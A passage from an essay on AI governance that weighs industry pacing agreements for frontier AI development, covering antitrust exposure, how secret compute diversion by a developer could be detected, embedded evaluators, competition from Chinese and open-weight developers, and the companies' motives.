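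An exemption for pacing agreements would remove the legal risk, but Gan does not call one harmless. Executives who meet to discuss how fast to do research could easily move on to launch dates and prices. A safer exemption would cover only limits on research and safety standards, and would require the companies to publish what they agreed and have a government official attend their meetings. Having a legislature set the limit would be simpler still, because companies that obey a law haven't made an agreement with each other. American courts generally protect companies that lobby together, so developers could jointly ask for a limit they might not be allowed to adopt by private agreement.

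This also weakens Sacks's challenge. If OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to slow down together without the government, they would have taken a legal risk that neither faced by slowing down separately.

### Checking what a rival has hidden

When its rivals keep to a common pace, a developer that secretly goes a little faster improves its chance of winning. How hard this cheating is to detect depends on the rule. Under Gan's strictest common rule, each developer puts 0.06% of its computing power into capability research. By the model's formulas, a developer that secretly used 0.12% would finish about six months before its two rivals and raise its chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 44%. No auditor could be expected to notice such a small diversion.

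A milder rule would be much easier to enforce. Under the best rule that delays completion by no more than 12 months, each developer puts 7.7% of its computing power into capability research. A developer that cheated would have to divert another 7.7% to finish about five months early. That amounts to tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide from someone who works in the building. The risk of catastrophe is 47% under the milder rule and 6% under the strict one, but both figures assume that every developer obeys.

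Counting chips would also miss a discovery that lets a company do the same research with less computing power. This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, who could see internal models and research plans. Amodei wants them to report incidents and to check training methods as well as finished models. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

Anthropic's evaluators lack the legal powers of bank supervisors and are there because the company invited them. Even legal powers may not be enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but hadn't done enough to make it fix them quickly.

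Rivals also need to hear what the evaluators find. In the stag hunt at the start of this section, the developer changed its mind because it learned the result of its rival's inspection. An audit that only the company's own board reads may improve safety at that company, but it gives competitors no assurance. Federal checks may have the same weakness. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind an executive order of 2 June (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The groups objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. Evaluators could reassure competitors without revealing trade secrets by telling them each month whether the company under evaluation is keeping to the agreed pace.

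Nvidia's signature on the accord might have helped with this, since it sells chips to most of the industry and knows roughly how many each company has, but nothing in the four layers gives it that role.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would catch up. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei partly accepts this argument. He wrote that American companies' lead over Chinese ones limits how far democracies can slow development, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if the slowdown exceeded that lead.

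On the public index described at the beginning, the best Chinese model was 93 days behind. Suppose Chinese developers kept going at full speed. If the American companies worked at half speed, their lead would last about six months, and at three-quarters speed it would last about a year. In either case, the slowdown would delay their work by about three months in total before Chinese developers caught up.

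Three months is much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's model, a common rule that delayed completion by three months would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 68%, while a 12-month delay would lower it to 47%. If this limit is accurate, an American slowdown would be worthwhile but far from sufficient.

The lead may be longer than it looks, since the index covers only released models and American companies have stronger unreleased ones. It might also shrink more slowly than in the calculation. Chinese developers can learn from the outputs of American models and from published research, so they may slow down somewhat when the leaders do. The gap between open-weight models and the frontier has stayed at roughly two to six months since 2024, even as the frontier sped up. This could be because the followers are partly copying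 the leaders, or because both are benefiting from the same new chips and ideas.

America can also try to lengthen its lead. Amodei wants it to keep its export controls on chips while it seeks a safety agreement with China. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei backs three bills for this purpose and thinks the lead is already large enough for reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. The lead may be large enough for embedded evaluators and audits, which take little time, but it is harder to believe that it allows a delay of a year or more unless China slows down too. An incident hotline is a modest start, because it lets each government learn about an accident without making any promise about the pace of development.

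Open-weight models would be a problem even if no Chinese company made them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them, and anyone can train the model further. Amazon makes the best American open-weight model. A common rule could cover its future releases, but the White House accord doesn't, because Amazon didn't sign it. If the rule left out open-weight developers, they would gradually catch up with the companies that obeyed it, and customers could switch to models with weaker safeguards.

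### Who would gain from a common pace

Sacks reasonably suspected that the companies wanted regulation to protect themselves from competition. Karpf notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was preparing to go public, had been profitable for two straight quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Berkowitz suggests a different selfish motive. Members of Congress were demanding action, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory pause, and publicly promising to slow down may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it hadn't chosen.

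Sacks and Karpf are similarly suspicious of the companies' motives but draw opposite conclusions. Sacks thinks companies that mean what they say should slow down on their own. Karpf thinks that a handful of companies racing for customers and investors with few restrictions is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and doubts that they should be allowed to regulate themselves. Doubts about a company's motives seem a better reason to have someone else write the rule than to have no rule.

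A rule isn't bad just because a firm has a selfish motive for supporting it. As Bueno de Mesquita pointed out, a firm can have selfish reasons to want limits that apply to everyone, and in a prisoner's dilemma such limits make all the firms better off. Asking who would lose from a particular rule is more useful than asking about motives. Expensive paperwork required of every AI company would hurt small ones most, while a limit that applied only above a high threshold of computing power or revenue would fall on the leaders.

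Even a limit of that kind could favour whoever is ahead when it begins. If every developer slows down by the same proportion, their order stays the same, and the leader no longer has to worry much about being overtaken. A rule that made the leader wait for the others would reduce its lead, so offering to accept one would be much better evidence of the leader's sincerity than calling for everybody to slow down equally.

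Some of Amodei's proposals would be costly for Anthropic. In passages of his November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. A company trying to protect itself would more likely ask for a single weak federal law and immunity for those who followed it. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points, and would let federal law override state rules on frontier AI only on the specific matters that law already covers.
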